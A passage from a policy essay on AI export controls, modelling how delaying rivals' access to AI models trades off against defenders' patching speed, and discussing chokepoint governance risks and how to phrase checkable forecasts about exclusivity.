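Real defences also arrive gradually. Suppose defenders repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every four months. After six months 35% are still vulnerable, and after seven months 30%. Holding attackers back for that seventh month prevents about a third of the harm they would have done in a month with no defences. If repairing half takes nine months instead, the extra month prevents about 60%. Each further month of delay prevents a little less harm than the one before, but still prevents some.

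If a hazard has no good defence, each month of delay removes a month of exposure, but the exposure never ends once it begins. Suppose that once a capability is widely available, the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% each month. Over ten years, the chance of at least one attack is 70%, and a six-month delay lowers it only to 68%. A temporary delay is therefore nearly useless unless somebody finds a defence in the meantime. Such hazards give the strongest reason for strict denial, but strict denial is no easier to maintain for them as costs fall. Pilz and colleagues therefore advise governments to watch for capabilities that strongly favour attackers and to prepare ways of restricting them before they spread. Chokepoints outside AI, such as DNA synthesis, may last longer than any restriction on models.

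AI can speed up both sides. Suppose it doubles the pace of research at every developer, which cuts the lag from six months to three. If it also doubles the speed of defence, the nine-month defence takes four and a half months and exposure falls from three months to one and a half. But AI may speed up only part of the defenders' work. Suppose they spend three of the nine months finding and writing repairs and six testing and installing them, and AI halves only the first part. Defence then takes seven and a half months, and exposure rises to four and a half. Even the four-month defence can become too slow. If defenders spend one month writing repairs and three installing them, the same speedup cuts the total to three and a half months, which is two weeks longer than the lag.

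Events in 2026 were closer to the uneven case. Repairs were the slow part of Project Glasswing, and GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed that a published repair can help attackers until people install it. In that case, installing repairs faster would help defenders more than finding flaws faster. But if only the leaders' research speeds up, the lag behind them grows and defenders gain time.

The calculation leaves out the harm delay can do. For every month that attackers lack a model, hospitals, students and security researchers may lack it too. If defences will be ready in time anyway, even a small harm is hard to justify.

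### What control costs

The June 2026 directive cut off allies along with everyone else. Lawfare recounts that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, under a licence that let any company download the model and run it on its own hardware, and advertised it as access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Work on both models must have begun before the order, so the order helped publicise them but did not prompt their development. The longer-term risk is that governments and companies will plan around the next order. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* warns that allies who find American policy unpredictable may begin to develop AI in other ways.

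Countries that turn to Chinese open models may exchange one dependence for another. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares the models to Huawei's telecoms business, with China giving away the weights and selling the products around them.

Denying a buyer chips also encourages it to make its own. Sastry and colleagues warn that China could eventually build a supply chain with no American involvement, which would leave the United States less able to govern AI through compute. This risk is a reason to save the strictest controls for cases where the time gained matters most.

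Control through a chokepoint gives power to whoever operates it. Sastry and colleagues list several dangers: companies may capture the regulator, officials may suppress dissent, records of who computes what may attract spies, and hackers may target a remote off switch. They propose narrow rules, judicial review and reassessing every threshold at least once a year. The June directive came in a private letter with few such protections. Another article in Lawfare questions whether a process with unknown standards and contested legal authority will reliably make anyone safer, and suggests that good relations with officials could count as much as safety. It adds that review before release does not address models that companies use only internally.

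Scher and colleagues answer that leaving AI alone also concentrates power. Without a treaty, they expect between one and ten people to end up in control of superintelligence. This comparison is relevant to a worldwide halt, but it does less to justify an export rule that lets the leading companies keep developing AI and only keeps their models from foreigners.

### Writing a claim that someone can check

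Vague goals make these trade-offs harder to judge. In the interview with Wiblin, Toner said that Americans could agree on hurting China without settling "how you would tell if they were succeeding". The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) gives an example from January 2026, when the government reopened a way to sell H200 chips to China while Congress was growing more interested in restricting Chinese access to chips through the cloud.

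A new exclusivity claim should name a test, a score, the people it expects to exclude, an end date, a reason and a probability. An invented example could read:

"There is a 60% chance that, through the end of 2027, no developer outside the United States will publish weights for a model that can exploit at least ten of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench to run an attacker's code, as measured by CAISI, because none will have enough advanced chips to train one."

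If such a model appears by the forecast's deadline, the forecast is wrong, whatever its developer used to train it. If none appears, the stated reason still needs checking. For example, if a foreign developer had plenty of chips but failed to build one, that would suggest it lacked something else.

A government that defends a control should also say whether it aims to deny rivals a capability or to keep a lead over them, and estimate the lag with and without the control. A forecast such as "This rule will lengthen the Chinese lag from seven months to nine by the end of 2027" can be proved wrong, unlike "This rule will protect American leadership." The estimate without the control will always be a judgment, but writing it down beforehand stops officials from choosing a convenient one later.

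Someone should also record claims on the day people make them, including the dull ones. That would remove the bias toward memorable failures and let readers judge the speakers as well as the claims. If a company or an official assigns a 60% chance to each of ten similar forecasts, about six should come true.
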